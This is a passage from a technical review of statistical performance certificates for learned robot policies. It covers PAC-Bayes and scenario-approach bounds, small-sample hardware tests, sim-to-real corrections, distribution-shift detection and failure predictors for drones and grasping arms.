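| Pushing boxes, easy | 88.8% | 93.7% | 12, 13 and 14 out of 15 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 79.1% | 86.4% | 12, 12 and 12 out of 15 |

The arm dropped or missed only one mug, which is wider at the base than at the rim. Nine of the 25 mugs were outside the simulated range of diameter or mass, including a 606-gram ceramic mug and an 86-gram rubber one. The certificate doesn't cover such mugs, so the arm's success with them is additional evidence that the policy is robust.

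In the easy pushing task, two of the three sets of trials fell below the certified rate. Ren and colleagues suspect that the causes were imperfect images from the real depth camera and small differences between the simulated and actual dynamics. This would also explain why grasping mugs went better. A grasp uses one image and one planned movement, whereas a push uses a new image five times a second, so an early error affects everything that follows. No experiment separated the two causes. Five of the 15 boxes were also larger or heavier than the simulated range allowed.

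The shortfall may not reflect a sim-to-real gap, because the pushing certificate bounds a graded cost, while the hardware figures appear to be counts of successful pushes. Even with a perfect simulator, fewer than 88.8% of pushes could succeed and the certificate could still be true. Measuring the final distances on the real table would have allowed a direct comparison.

The hard task met its certified rate mainly because its bound was looser. Averaged over the three sets, hardware success was 7.0 points below the simulated figure in the easy task and 6.4 points below it in the hard task. But the certified rate was only 4.9 points below the simulated figure in the easy task, compared with 7.3 in the hard one. With 2,000 training environments instead of 1,000, the certified rate for the hard task rises to 81.0%, and the same hardware result would have fallen short of it.

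### What small samples can show

For 18 successes in 20 independent trials, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the drone's real success rate could be well above or well below 88.6%. A drone that crashed on a quarter of all courses would still succeed at least 18 times in 20 about 9% of the time. The apparent shortfall in pushing is also inconclusive. An arm with a true success rate of 88.8% would complete 12 or fewer of 15 pushes about 23% of the time.

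How many trials would reveal a real success rate five points below the certified one? Let p₀ be the certified rate and p₁ the real rate. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. The usual approximation gives

n ≈ [ ( 1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₀ − p₁) ]².

| Task | Hardware trials run | Independent trials needed |
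|---|---|---|
| Drone | 20 | 280 |
| Grasping mugs | 75 | 190 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 45 | 275 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 45 | 430 |

In the pushing rows, the certified figure is treated as a success rate. With 20 flights and the same limit on false alarms, a test would detect a five-point shortfall only about one time in ten. Detecting a ten-point shortfall is easier but would still take about 75 flights.

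The second column also overstates the evidence, because repeated trials with the same object do not sample new objects. If results for the same mug have a correlation of ρ, three tries with each of 25 mugs give as much information as 75/(1 + 2ρ) independent trials. That is 75 if the shape of the mug makes no difference and 25 if it fully determines the result. Even a perfect record on 25 randomly chosen mugs would show only that the success rate is at least 88.7%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is at least 93.0% would take 42 mugs without a failure. The 15 boxes are only ten different objects, because Ren and colleagues placed some wooden blocks in two or three orientations and counted each orientation as a separate box.

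Ren and colleagues picked the mugs for their variety of shapes and materials, so the mugs were not a random sample either. According to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024), the trials in a valid test must be independent and come from the same distribution, and the tester should write down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions beforehand. Continuing until the results look good breaks these conditions, and so does testing while the light fades at sunset.

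Their paper also revives a little-used lower bound that is as tight as any valid one can be. This method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing the bound. For 18 successes in 20 trials, the ordinary one-sided bound at 95% confidence is 71.7%, and the randomised one falls between 71.7% and 78.4%. This is an improvement, but it can't replace a few hundred trials.

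A few hundred trials are practical for many tasks. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating OpenVLA, a general-purpose manipulation policy, took more than 2,500 rollouts and more than 100 hours of labour, or roughly two and a half minutes per rollout. At that rate, 280 trials would take about 11 hours. The AutoEval system automates this work, using one learned model to detect whether the robot succeeded and another policy to reset the scene. It runs 500 trials in 24 hours, and a person steps in about three times a day. Because it resets the same scene each time, the trials vary the starting positions but not the objects. Testing on new objects could require 280 different mugs, for example, and collecting them may be harder than running the trials.

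### Computing the certificate on hardware

The certificate would apply directly to the real robot if the designer measured the training cost on that robot, as Majumdar and colleagues suggest for grasping.

Repeating the simulated procedure on real robots would take a very long time. Running 100 steering rules on 1,000 courses would take 100,000 flights. For the mugs, Ren and colleagues computed the final bound by running 10,000 sampled policies in all 500 environments. On a real robot, that would be five million grasps, or about 27 years at 500 a day, not counting training.

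Most of the five million grasps are unnecessary. Since the inequality holds for every posterior, the designer can train in simulation and use the real arm only to measure the training cost of the finished posterior. The designer can also draw a new policy for each grasp instead of trying every policy on every mug. The grasps are then independent, so 10,000 of them (20 per mug) need no larger an allowance for sampling error than the five million did. This would take 20 days at 500 grasps a day. With one grasp per mug, 500 in all, the certified failure rate would be about 11% instead of 7.0%, assuming the same observed failure rate and KL divergence as in simulation.

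A PAC-Bayes certificate is worth computing only if the designer also used the 500 mugs for training. If not, an ordinary test is better, because 8 failures on 500 new mugs would put the failure rate below about 3.5% with 99% confidence. In both cases, the guarantee applies to mugs in general only if the 500 are a random sample of mugs.

### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Since 2025, several groups have tried to reduce the number of hardware trials by adding simulated ones. SureSim, by Badithela and colleagues, pairs some trials in real environments with trials in simulated copies of them. It corrects the average simulated score by adding a *rectifier*, the average of Y − f over these pairs, where Y is the real score and f is the simulated score.

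In one experiment, researchers trained a policy on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects, with partial credit for a grasp. They used 60 real objects, each with a simulated copy, and 700 more simulated objects. The average score was 0.246 on the real objects, 0.188 on their copies and 0.174 on the other simulated objects. The rectifier is the real average minus the copies' average, or 0.058. Adding it to the average of about 0.175 over all 760 simulated objects gives an estimate of 0.233 for the average real score.

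The real trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval with an average width of 0.187. Adding the simulations reduced the width to 0.160. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so matching that width with real trials alone would have taken about 82 objects. The arm tried each object from five starting positions, so the 60 real data points required 300 rollouts. Averaging the five runs and counting each object once avoids the problem with the repeated mugs.

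More simulations can't narrow the interval indefinitely, because the rectifier still rests on 60 objects. Its variance is

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2·Cov(Y, f),

and the simulations help only if this is smaller than Var(Y). That requires the correlation between real and simulated scores to exceed half the ratio of their standard deviations, simulated to real. For the tomato policy the correlation was 0.70, and the rectifier's variance was 0.054, compared with 0.104 for the real scores. In the experiment where SureSim saved no trials, a stronger policy had an average real score of 0.983. The correlation was about −0.05, and the rectifier varied twice as much as the real scores. This is a discouraging result for certification, where the aim is a robot that rarely fails. When failures are rare, the real scores already vary little, and the simulator has to predict which few environments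 cause them.

Newer simulators reproduce average scores closely. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compares real and simulated scores for 22 combinations of robot and task, and finds a correlation of 0.97 and an average difference of 0.04. These figures do not show that SureSim would work well with the same simulators, because a simulator can rank tasks correctly by difficulty without predicting whether the arm will drop a particular mug. Also, the policies in the benchmark learned from real data, while the PAC-Bayes policies learned in simulation and could have learned to rely on its inaccuracies. Video models that predict the results of a robot's actions could also provide trials without a physical robot, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that they too need checking against paired real outcomes.

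Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid pairing. Their method tests every possible average score μ by placing imaginary bets against it. For each μ, the bettor starts with one unit of wealth, and each real score y multiplies it by 1 + λ(y − μ), where λ is the stake. If μ is the true average, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rules out any μ whose wealth gets that high. With μ = 0.5 and a stake of 1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so eight successes in a row bring it to 25.6 and rule out a success rate of 50%.

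The method uses simulators only to help choose its bets, and it gives more weight to those that predicted earlier real scores well. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid. The tester may also stop at any time. With 30 or fewer real trials, the method's intervals were about 32% narrower on average than those of the methods it was compared with. Most of the comparisons left out SureSim, which needs paired trials, and the tests on two of the three physical robots used made-up score distributions instead of simulators.

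A designer could also use paired trials to extend a PAC-Bayes certificate to hardware. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the probability that the real robot fails where the simulated one succeeds. If this never happens in 60 random paired trials with mugs, its probability is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. Adding that to the certified 7.0% gives a bound of 11.9% for the physical arm, with 94% overall confidence. But the 60 real trials would probably include no more than one or two failures. With one failure, they would show with 95% confidence that the real failure rate is below 7.7%, without a simulator or PAC-Bayes bound.

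## What happens when deployment environments differ from the training ones?

A deployed robot may meet environments from outside the distribution D that its certificate covers. An arm trained on mugs may have to grasp bowls, and a drone trained in still air may meet wind. Researchers have widened the bound to cover distributions near D, tested for a shift away from D after deployment, and trained a second network that predicts failures while the robot is running.

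### A bound for every nearby distribution

Majumdar and colleagues assume that the new environments come from a distribution D′ with KL(D′‖D) ≤ B, and assume nothing else about D′. Write q for the policy's failure rate under D and p for its failure rate under D′. Each run ends in failure or success, so each distribution of environments amounts to a biased coin. Replacing environments by outcomes cannot increase the divergence (the data-processing inequality again), and the posterior over policies is the same in both cases. Therefore

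kl(p‖q) ≤ KL(D′‖D) ≤ B.

The robust bound is the largest p that satisfies this inequality when q is the ordinary certified failure rate.

They tested it on the variant of the driving task in which all the cylinders in a course have the same radius. Small radii were more common in the training courses. In the test courses, every radius between 10 cm and 1.1 metres was equally likely, which raised the average by 11 cm. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.0819. With 5,000 training courses, the ordinary certified failure rate is 7.0%. The robust bound is then about 19.4%, because 0.0819 falls between kl(0.19‖0.07), which is 0.078, and kl(0.20‖0.07), which is 0.090. The published figure is 19.7%, probably slightly higher because the training minimised a simpler formula, B + log(1 + (e − 1)q), with the square-root bound in place of q. The vehicle's true failure rate on the test courses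 was 8.2%.

Most of that gap would remain with unlimited data. The vehicle failed on about 5.4% of courses from D, and even if the designer knew this figure exactly, the robust bound would be 16.6%. The bound has to hold for every distribution within 0.0819 of D, including one where the courses that the vehicle crashes on are about three times as common, whereas the actual shift only made the cylinders larger.

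The bound also rises quickly with B. The table starts from a certified rate of 7.0%.

| B | Robust bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% |
| 0.0819 | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 27.8% |
| 0.5 | 42.9% |
| 2.66 or more | 100% |

The divergence of 0.0819 is small partly because all the cylinders in a course share a single randomly drawn radius. If 30 cylinders had independently drawn radii from the same two distributions, the divergences would add up to about 2.5, and the robust bound would be about 97%.

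The more serious objection is that nobody knows B in practice. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they defined both distributions themselves. A designer who has only a sample of the new environments would usually do better to compute an ordinary certificate from that sample. In the same experiment, an ordinary certificate computed from 500 courses from the test distribution gave a rate of 17.0%, while the robust bound computed from 10,000 courses from the training distribution was 18.5%.

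B may also be infinite, which happens whenever D′ gives positive probability to something that D excludes. Suppose the training courses have at most 40 cylinders, and the new courses differ only in that one in a hundred has 41. The KL divergence is then infinite and the robust bound is useless, although the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point. The method extends to other measures of divergence, including total variation, which handles this case well because the expected cost can rise by at most the total variation between D and D′. Total variation does not help with the move from mugs to bowls, where the two distributions do not overlap and the total variation is 1.

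### Generating harder environments

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) measures shifts by the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can be finite even when the distributions don't overlap. Suppose the training objects have lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. If the lengths in deployment are spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres, the distance is 1, and if they are spread evenly between 2 and 3 metres, it is 2. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

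A distance between environments is useful here only if it reflects how hard each environment is for the robot. DRAGEN learns such a distance and uses it to create new training environments.

1. Train an autoencoder to compress each environment into a short code and rebuild it. Train a further network to predict the policy's cost from the code, and limit how sharply its prediction can change from one code to a nearby one.
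2. Take the codes of some existing environments and move each in the direction that raises the predicted cost, with a penalty for the distance moved.
3. Decode the results into new environments, such as mugs with smaller openings, add them to the training set, and retrain the policy.

The experiments repeated this cycle 30 times. In one experiment, a policy had to swing up a pendulum using a camera mounted on it, which faced a backdrop with a coloured landmark. Training used landmarks of normal size and position. DRAGEN got a higher reward than every alternative when the landmark was nearer the centre, farther out, smaller or larger than in training. On the original backdrops, it scored slightly lower than ordinary training (0.86 against 0.89). In another experiment, a real robot arm tried to grasp 40 household objects using policies trained on synthetic ones. The three DRAGEN policies grasped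 39, 39 and 38 objects, compared with 34, 34 and 33 for policies trained without extra objects and 36 each for policies trained with randomly assembled shapes.

This is good evidence for the training method, but it does not provide a certificate. If the predicted cost changes by at most γ per unit of distance, its average over any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training set can rise by at most γρ. This bound covers only the predicted cost, which may be wrong for an unfamiliar object, and a tiny change in shape can turn a successful grasp into a failure. The designer would also have to know ρ, which the algorithm does not fix. It stops changing an environment once the predicted cost has risen by a set amount. A designer could, however, use the generated environments to train a prior, as Agarwal and colleagues did with synthetic ones.

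### Treating a violated bound as evidence

Farid, Veer and colleagues test for a shift without assuming any limit on its size. They compare the robot's costs after deployment with its certificate, the derandomised bound for a single policy π, and treat costs far above that bound as evidence that the deployment distribution D′ differs from the training distribution D. They count a change of distribution as a shift only if it raises the expected cost, so that C_D′(π) > C_D(π).

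Let U be the certified upper bound and Ĉ′ the average cost of n runs in new environments. If those environments are no harder than the old ones, the true cost is at most U. Hoeffding's inequality then says that n runs would average Ĉ′ or more with probability at most

exp( −2n(Ĉ′ − U)² ), for Ĉ′ above U.

The *hypothesis test* reports a shift when this number falls below a chosen level, such as 0.05. The mug-grasping policy had a certified failure rate of 10%, so three failures in three attempts would give exp(−2 × 3 × 0.9²), or about 0.008.

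The *confidence-interval test* reports a shift when

Ĉ′ − √( log(1/δ′) / 2n ) > U.

The chance of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, where δ allows for an unrepresentative training set and δ′ for an unrepresentative set of new runs. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, that chance is at most 5%. A matching test uses a PAC-Bayes lower bound on the training distribution's cost to declare that the new environments are no harder, and the designer can also limit the probability that this declaration is wrong. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

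The limit on misses covers only cases where the detector wrongly reports that the new mugs are no harder than the training ones, so a detector that always answered "unknown" would satisfy it. The detector also can never report "no harder" for a policy that seldom fails. With 500 mugs, the lower bound is at least 14 percentage points below the training cost. For a policy that fails less than 10% of the time, that puts the bound below zero, so even a perfect record on the new mugs can't show that they are no harder.

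The hardware trials used the mug-grasping arm and the Parrot Swing drone, both with policies trained in simulation.

| Change | Trials | Shift reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Bowls instead of mugs | 3 | Yes |
| Mugs placed across a range of up to 0.4 m | 10 per range | No |
| Mugs placed across a range of 0.5 m | 10 | Yes |
| Drone with fewer obstacles | 10 | No |
| Drone with narrower gaps | 10 | No |
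| Drone in still air | 10 | No |
| Drone in the strongest wind, about 5 m/s | 10 | Yes |

In simulation, the tests needed four bowls to report a shift, and they also reported one for mugs placed across 0.4 metres. The result in still air means that the move from simulation to the real drone did not by itself violate the bound by enough to count as a shift.

Farid and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes tests with two popular detectors, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, which look for unusual outputs from the policy's network. In one simulated setting with only four obstacles, the drone's expected cost was almost the same as in training, yet the two detectors reported a shift in 100% and 98.6% of the test sets. The PAC-Bayes tests did so in 0.1%. The two detectors also can't detect wind, because it doesn't appear in the network's depth image input. They were better than the PAC-Bayes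 tests at detecting small increases in difficulty, but they raised too many false alarms, even on environments drawn from D.

The PAC-Bayes tests quickly detected the change to bowls because the arm failed on most of them, but they are much slower when the change is moderate. If the arm's failure rate on new objects were 30%, the hypothesis test would need about 38 attempts to reject a bound of 10%, and about 150 if the rate were 20%. The test also cannot be expected to detect an increase that stays below the bound. A closely related mug policy failed on 1.6% of simulated test mugs, so its failure rate could increase sixfold without exceeding a certified bound of 10%.

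For tasks that end in success or failure, an exact binomial test would save some attempts. With ten grasps and a bound of 10%, it needs four failures to report a shift at the 5% level, while Hoeffding's inequality needs five. The guarantee also assumes that the tester fixes the number of attempts beforehand. An operator who wants to check after every grasp could use the betting method of Chen and Weng, which remains valid under early stopping. For a bound of 10% and a stake of 4, each failure multiplies the bettor's wealth by 4.6 and each success by 0.6, so two failures at the start are enough to pass the threshold of 20 for reporting a shift.

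These refinements don't remove the main limitation, which is that the robot has to perform badly before anyone learns of the shift. This is tolerable when the arm drops a bowl, but not when a car hits a pedestrian. A graded cost helps a little. The drone's cost rises as the drone passes closer to an obstacle, so near misses can reveal a shift before a crash. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting the costs instead of waiting to observe them.

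### Predicting failure during a run

Farid, Snyder and colleagues train a *failure predictor*, a network that monitors the robot's camera images and raises an alarm if it predicts that the run will fail. The robot can then stop or ask for help. The policy is fixed and can be any policy. The prior and posterior are now distributions over predictors, and the loss on a rollout is 1 if the predictor misses a failure or raises an alarm during a successful run. The usual PAC-Bayes inequality then bounds the probability that the predictor makes an error in a new environment.

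A failure predictor may have a low error rate and still be useless, because a predictor that never raises an alarm is right whenever the robot succeeds. Farid and colleagues give a toy problem in which a run fails if the sum of an observed number and a hidden one, each between −1 and 1, exceeds 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. Success is more likely than failure whatever the observed number is, so the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm and misses every failure.

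They therefore derived separate bounds on the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of successful runs that it interrupts. The designer chooses how much weight each gets in training. Let f be a lower estimate of the share of runs that fail, and suppose that failures are rarer than successes. Then, with high probability,

miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + (5/3)·√( (1 − f)·log(2/δ) / (N·f) ) + √R / f,

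where R is the same quantity as in the square-root bound, with the divergence now between distributions over predictors. Both penalties grow as failures become rarer. If the policy fails in 1% of runs, the last term alone is above 2 with 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, so the bound says nothing. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their own policies failed in 12% of runs or more.

The experiments tested failure predictors for a drone and a mug-grasping arm, using 10,000 environments for each drone bound and 5,000 for each arm bound. In one drone setting, extra obstacles were hidden from view behind others. The arm's policy was saved at three stages of training. The errors in the table include both missed failures and false alarms.

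| Setting | Policy's failure rate | Certified error rate | Error rate in simulation | Errors on hardware | Missed failures on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 0 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 0 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 0 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 1 |
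| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 | 1 |

The certified error rate also limits crashes, because every missed failure counts as an error. If the drone always stops safely after an alarm, it will crash on at most 12.8% of random courses, compared with 25.3% without the predictor. The drone takes about half a second to stop, so the alarm has to come at least ten images before the collision. The gain is smaller for the best grasping policy, where a predictor that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of 12.4% and the certified error rate is 8.7%.

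These guarantees also assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as the ones used to train the predictor, but the policy itself can have been trained on a different one. A company that moves an old policy to a new kind of warehouse could therefore keep the policy unchanged and train a predictor on a sample of the new warehouses. If the environments then shift in a way that the sample does not represent, neither bound is guaranteed to hold.

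### Failure detectors since 2025

More recent detectors mostly monitor policies learned from human demonstrations, and they use conformal prediction instead of PAC-Bayes bounds. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a score that rises when the robot's observations or actions look unfamiliar. It uses the scores from a set of successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of the task. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a chosen probability, α, of ever crossing the threshold.

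This guarantee covers only false alarms. The designer needs no examples of failure, which is a great practical advantage over the PAC-Bayes predictor, which used thousands of labelled rollouts. But without such examples, the method can't bound missed failures. Like other conformal guarantees, this one also holds only on average over calibration sets.

Alarm thresholds also depend on unchanged conditions. Xu and colleagues had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. They then changed the folding task by crumpling the towel beforehand and adding an unfamiliar spatula, and the spill task by replacing the usual towel with a green one. With thresholds from the original conditions, most of the scores they tested performed worse, and some raised an alarm on nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the successful runs were slower and jerkier than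 before. Thresholds set separately for each condition worked better, but setting them requires successful runs in the new conditions.

An unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a detector, FIPER, that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually scattered. Across five tasks, it caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Their theorem limiting false alarms does not cover the threshold used for those results. With a threshold that the theorem does cover, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised an alarm in 16% of successful runs. That false alarm rate is still well above the 1–10% they allowed for, but it does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to familiar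 scenes, because many of the test runs took place in altered ones. They also trained and calibrated the detector on the same runs, while the theorem requires separate sets.

Detectors published in 2026 still set their thresholds this way. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for example, calibrates its threshold on successful runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address shift directly for policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, rerun the policy, and include these runs when they train and calibrate the detector. They do not assume that the altered runs match those in deployment, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies there, and they support the method with experiments instead.

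The results are mixed. On a real arm running the policy π₀, the altered runs raised the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. The policy failed so often that an alarm sounding on every run would score 0.73. With a second policy, π₀-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77.

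## How do the certificates compare with those of the scenario approach?

Control theorists could get guarantees from random samples more than a decade before the first PAC-Bayes certificate for a robot. In the *scenario approach*, an engineer samples N situations, called scenarios. Each might be a gust of wind, the unknown mass of a payload or a whole environment. The engineer chooses the best design that meets a requirement in all N scenarios, and a theorem bounds the probability that this design violates the requirement in a new one.

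Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, developed the scenario approach for problems in which a design must satisfy a constraint for every possible value of an unknown quantity. They kept only a random sample of the constraints and showed that, if the sample is large enough, the resulting design violates only a small share of the others. Majumdar and colleagues object that a related method, chance-constrained programming, typically requires an explicit description of the uncertainty, but the scenario approach needs only a sample.

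### The few scenarios that matter

Suppose a design consists of d numbers, such as the gains of a controller, and the engineer minimises some cost over all designs that meet the requirement in every sampled scenario. The problem is *convex* if the cost is convex and, whenever two designs meet the requirement in a scenario, every design between them does too. Write V for the probability that the chosen design violates the requirement in a new scenario. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for convex problems

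P( V > ε ) ≤ Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives an upper bound on V that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The formula contains d because only a few scenarios determine the design. Campi and Garatti illustrate this with 1,650 random points in a plane and the straight strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip, and three points on its edges determine it. Removing any other point does not change the strip. A scenario whose removal changes the design is a *support constraint*, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them.

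This limit already bounds the average violation. If the engineer draws N + 1 scenarios, at most d of them are support constraints, and the last one drawn is as likely as any other to be among them. The last scenario violates the design computed from the first N only if it is a support constraint, so the average of V is at most d/(N + 1). With d = 10 and N = 1,000, the bound is 1.0%.

The full formula takes a few more steps. Campi and Garatti first treat problems that always have exactly d support constraints.

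1. Among m scenarios, every group of d is equally likely to be the group that determines the design, so each has probability 1/(m choose d).
2. A given group determines the design when the other m − d scenarios all comply with the design that the group produces. If that design has violation probability α, they all comply with probability (1 − α)^(m−d).
3. The average of (1 − α)^(m−d) must therefore equal 1/(m choose d) for every m. Only one distribution of α has this property, the one in which α is at most a with probability aᵈ.
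4. For N scenarios, adding up the probability that each group determines the design and has a violation above ε gives the sum in the formula.

The formula is exact for these problems, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions, and it is an upper bound for other convex problems. It is also much tighter than the earlier formula. Guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 1% with d = 10 and a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁵ requires 2,942 scenarios instead of 8,675.

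### Counting them afterwards

Steering around obstacles is a non-convex problem. A vehicle may be able to pass a cylinder on the left or on the right, but a steering setting halfway between the two would make it hit the cylinder. Without convexity, the number of support constraints can exceed d, the number of decision variables. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) give an example in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* where removing any one of six constraints changes the solution.

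Their remedy is to compute the design first and then look for a small group of scenarios that would have produced the same design on its own. The engineer can find such a group by dropping the scenarios one at a time and leaving each one out if the design stays the same. If the group has k members, the bound is

ε(k) = 1 − [ δ / ( N · (N choose k) ) ]^( 1/(N−k) ).

Campi and Garatti (2018), in *Wait-and-judge Scenario Optimization*, had given this kind of after-the-fact assessment its name. Their bound was tighter, but it assumed that only one minimal group of scenarios reproduces the design, and non-convex problems often have several. Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, proved that a tighter bound holds without that assumption. In terms of coin tosses, their ε is the solution of

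N·ε·P(exactly k heads) = δ·P(more than k heads),

where the coin lands heads with probability ε and the engineer tosses it N times.

Counting the scenarios that determine a design after computing it helps most when the design has many variables and few such scenarios. For a convex design with 100 variables and 1,000 scenarios, the formula based on d gives a bound of about 12.3% at 99% confidence. If only ten scenarios turn out to determine the design, the bound falls to about 2.5%.

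The 99% applies to the procedure as a whole, before anyone knows the count. Garatti and Campi, in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, prove that attaching a probability to the bound *given* the observed count requires some information beyond the data. If the count is usually ten but occasionally two by luck, all the false bounds could occur when the count is two. A mild prior on the distribution of the count is enough to rule this out. The same caution applies to a PAC-Bayes certificate with an unusually low training cost.

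### A thousand samples and no failures

The table gives bounds for N = 1,000 and 99% confidence. In every row, the chosen design or policy met the requirement in all 1,000 samples.

| Design | What the choice depends on | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | Nothing | 0.46% |
| One of 50 policies, PAC-Bayes | 50 candidates, equal prior weights | 1.26% |
| Convex design | 10 decision variables | 1.87% |
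| Non-convex design, Garatti and Campi | 10 decisive scenarios | 2.5% |
| Non-convex design, Campi and colleagues | 10 decisive scenarios | 6.4% |

For the convex design, ε is 1.87% because a coin with that probability of heads has a 0.01 probability of giving fewer than ten heads in 1,000 tosses. For PAC-Bayes, putting all the weight on one of 50 policies adds log 50 = 3.91 to the fixed term log(2√N/δ) = 8.75, so c = 12.66/1,000 = 0.01266. When the training cost is zero, kl(0‖q) = −log(1 − q), so the certified failure rate is 1 − exp(−0.01266), or 1.26%.

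The order of these two rows depends on the numbers chosen for the example. A convex design with five variables has a bound of about 1.2%, slightly below the PAC-Bayes figure, and with about 25,000 candidate policies the PAC-Bayes bound would rise to 1.87%, matching the scenario bound for ten variables. The two methods also choose from different sets, 50 fixed policies in one case and a continuous range of ten-variable designs in the other. The larger set may contain a design that never fails in training even if each of the 50 policies fails at least once.

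A union bound gives a tighter certificate than PAC-Bayes for one of 50 policies with a perfect record. A policy with a failure rate of ε passes all 1,000 samples by luck with probability (1 − ε)^1,000, and adding up this probability over 50 policies gives a bound of 0.85% on the failure rate. The PAC-Bayes bound is higher because it includes the term log(2√N), which lets the same inequality also cover random mixtures of policies and training costs above zero.

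### Point by point

| | PAC-Bayes certificates | Scenario approach |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Independent draws from one unknown distribution | The same |
| Quantity bounded | Average cost between 0 and 1 | Probability of violating a requirement |
| Object certified | A random mixture of policies, or one policy at a looser bound | One design |
| Measure of complexity | KL divergence from the prior | Number of variables, or of decisive scenarios |
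| Failures in training | Part of the training cost | None in the basic version |
| Convexity | Not needed | Needed only for the formula based on d |
| Neural policies that use images | Certified in simulation | Difficult without a special training procedure |

Both methods make the same assumption about sampling, so distribution shift causes the same problems for a scenario certificate, as does using 500 mugs rescaled from a few dozen shapes. An engineer who needs one fixed policy gets it directly from the scenario approach, without the extra terms in the derandomised PAC-Bayes bound.

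To get a low PAC-Bayes bound, a designer has to choose a good prior before seeing the data. The wait-and-judge bound requires no prior and can be low even for a design that nobody expected, as long as few scenarios determine it. Neither bound measures complexity simply by counting parameters. The mug-grasping policy of Ren and colleagues has only ten adjustable parameters, but an engineer could not use the convex formula with d = 10, because the set of latent codes that lift a given mug need not be convex.

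Training failures are a more serious obstacle for robots. The vehicle with 50 steering rules hits something on roughly one course in twelve, so almost certainly none of its rules gets through 1,000 random courses without a collision. The basic scenario problem then has no solution. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* relaxes the requirement by extending the convex theory to designs computed after the engineer discards some sampled constraints, and Garatti and Campi (2023), in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, let a non-convex design violate some scenarios. The violated scenarios loosen the bound, much as training failures raise a PAC-Bayes certificate.

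The tighter bound of Garatti and Campi is hard to apply to neural networks because it assumes that adding a scenario that the design already handles does not change the design. Gradient descent generally changes the weights whenever the training set changes, even if the policy already succeeds in the new environment. Every training environment then helps to determine the final policy, so k equals N and the bound is 100%. Veer and Majumdar observed that control theorists had used PAC bounds to learn robust controllers but had not extended them to neural policies that act on images.

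### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti avoid this in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (2023) by controlling which data the training algorithm receives. Their procedure would work as follows on a robot.

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training set T.
2. Run the current policy in every environment outside T, and stop if it succeeds in all of them.
3. Otherwise, add the environment with the worst failure to T, retrain the policy on T, and return to step 2.

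The final policy depends only on the environments in T. If any of the others were deleted, the procedure would still pick the same environments in the same order and stop at the same point. T is therefore a compressed version of the dataset, and its size can replace k in a scenario bound. The theorem that allows this comes from *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023). It places no restriction on the training algorithm, and its bound does not depend on the number of weights in the network. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the current version of the formula gives a bound of 1.3% if T has three members, 2.5% if it has ten and 7.8% if it has 50.

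The initial policy plays a role similar to a PAC-Bayes prior. A better initial policy leaves fewer failures to correct, so T stays small, but the environments used to train it no longer count towards N.

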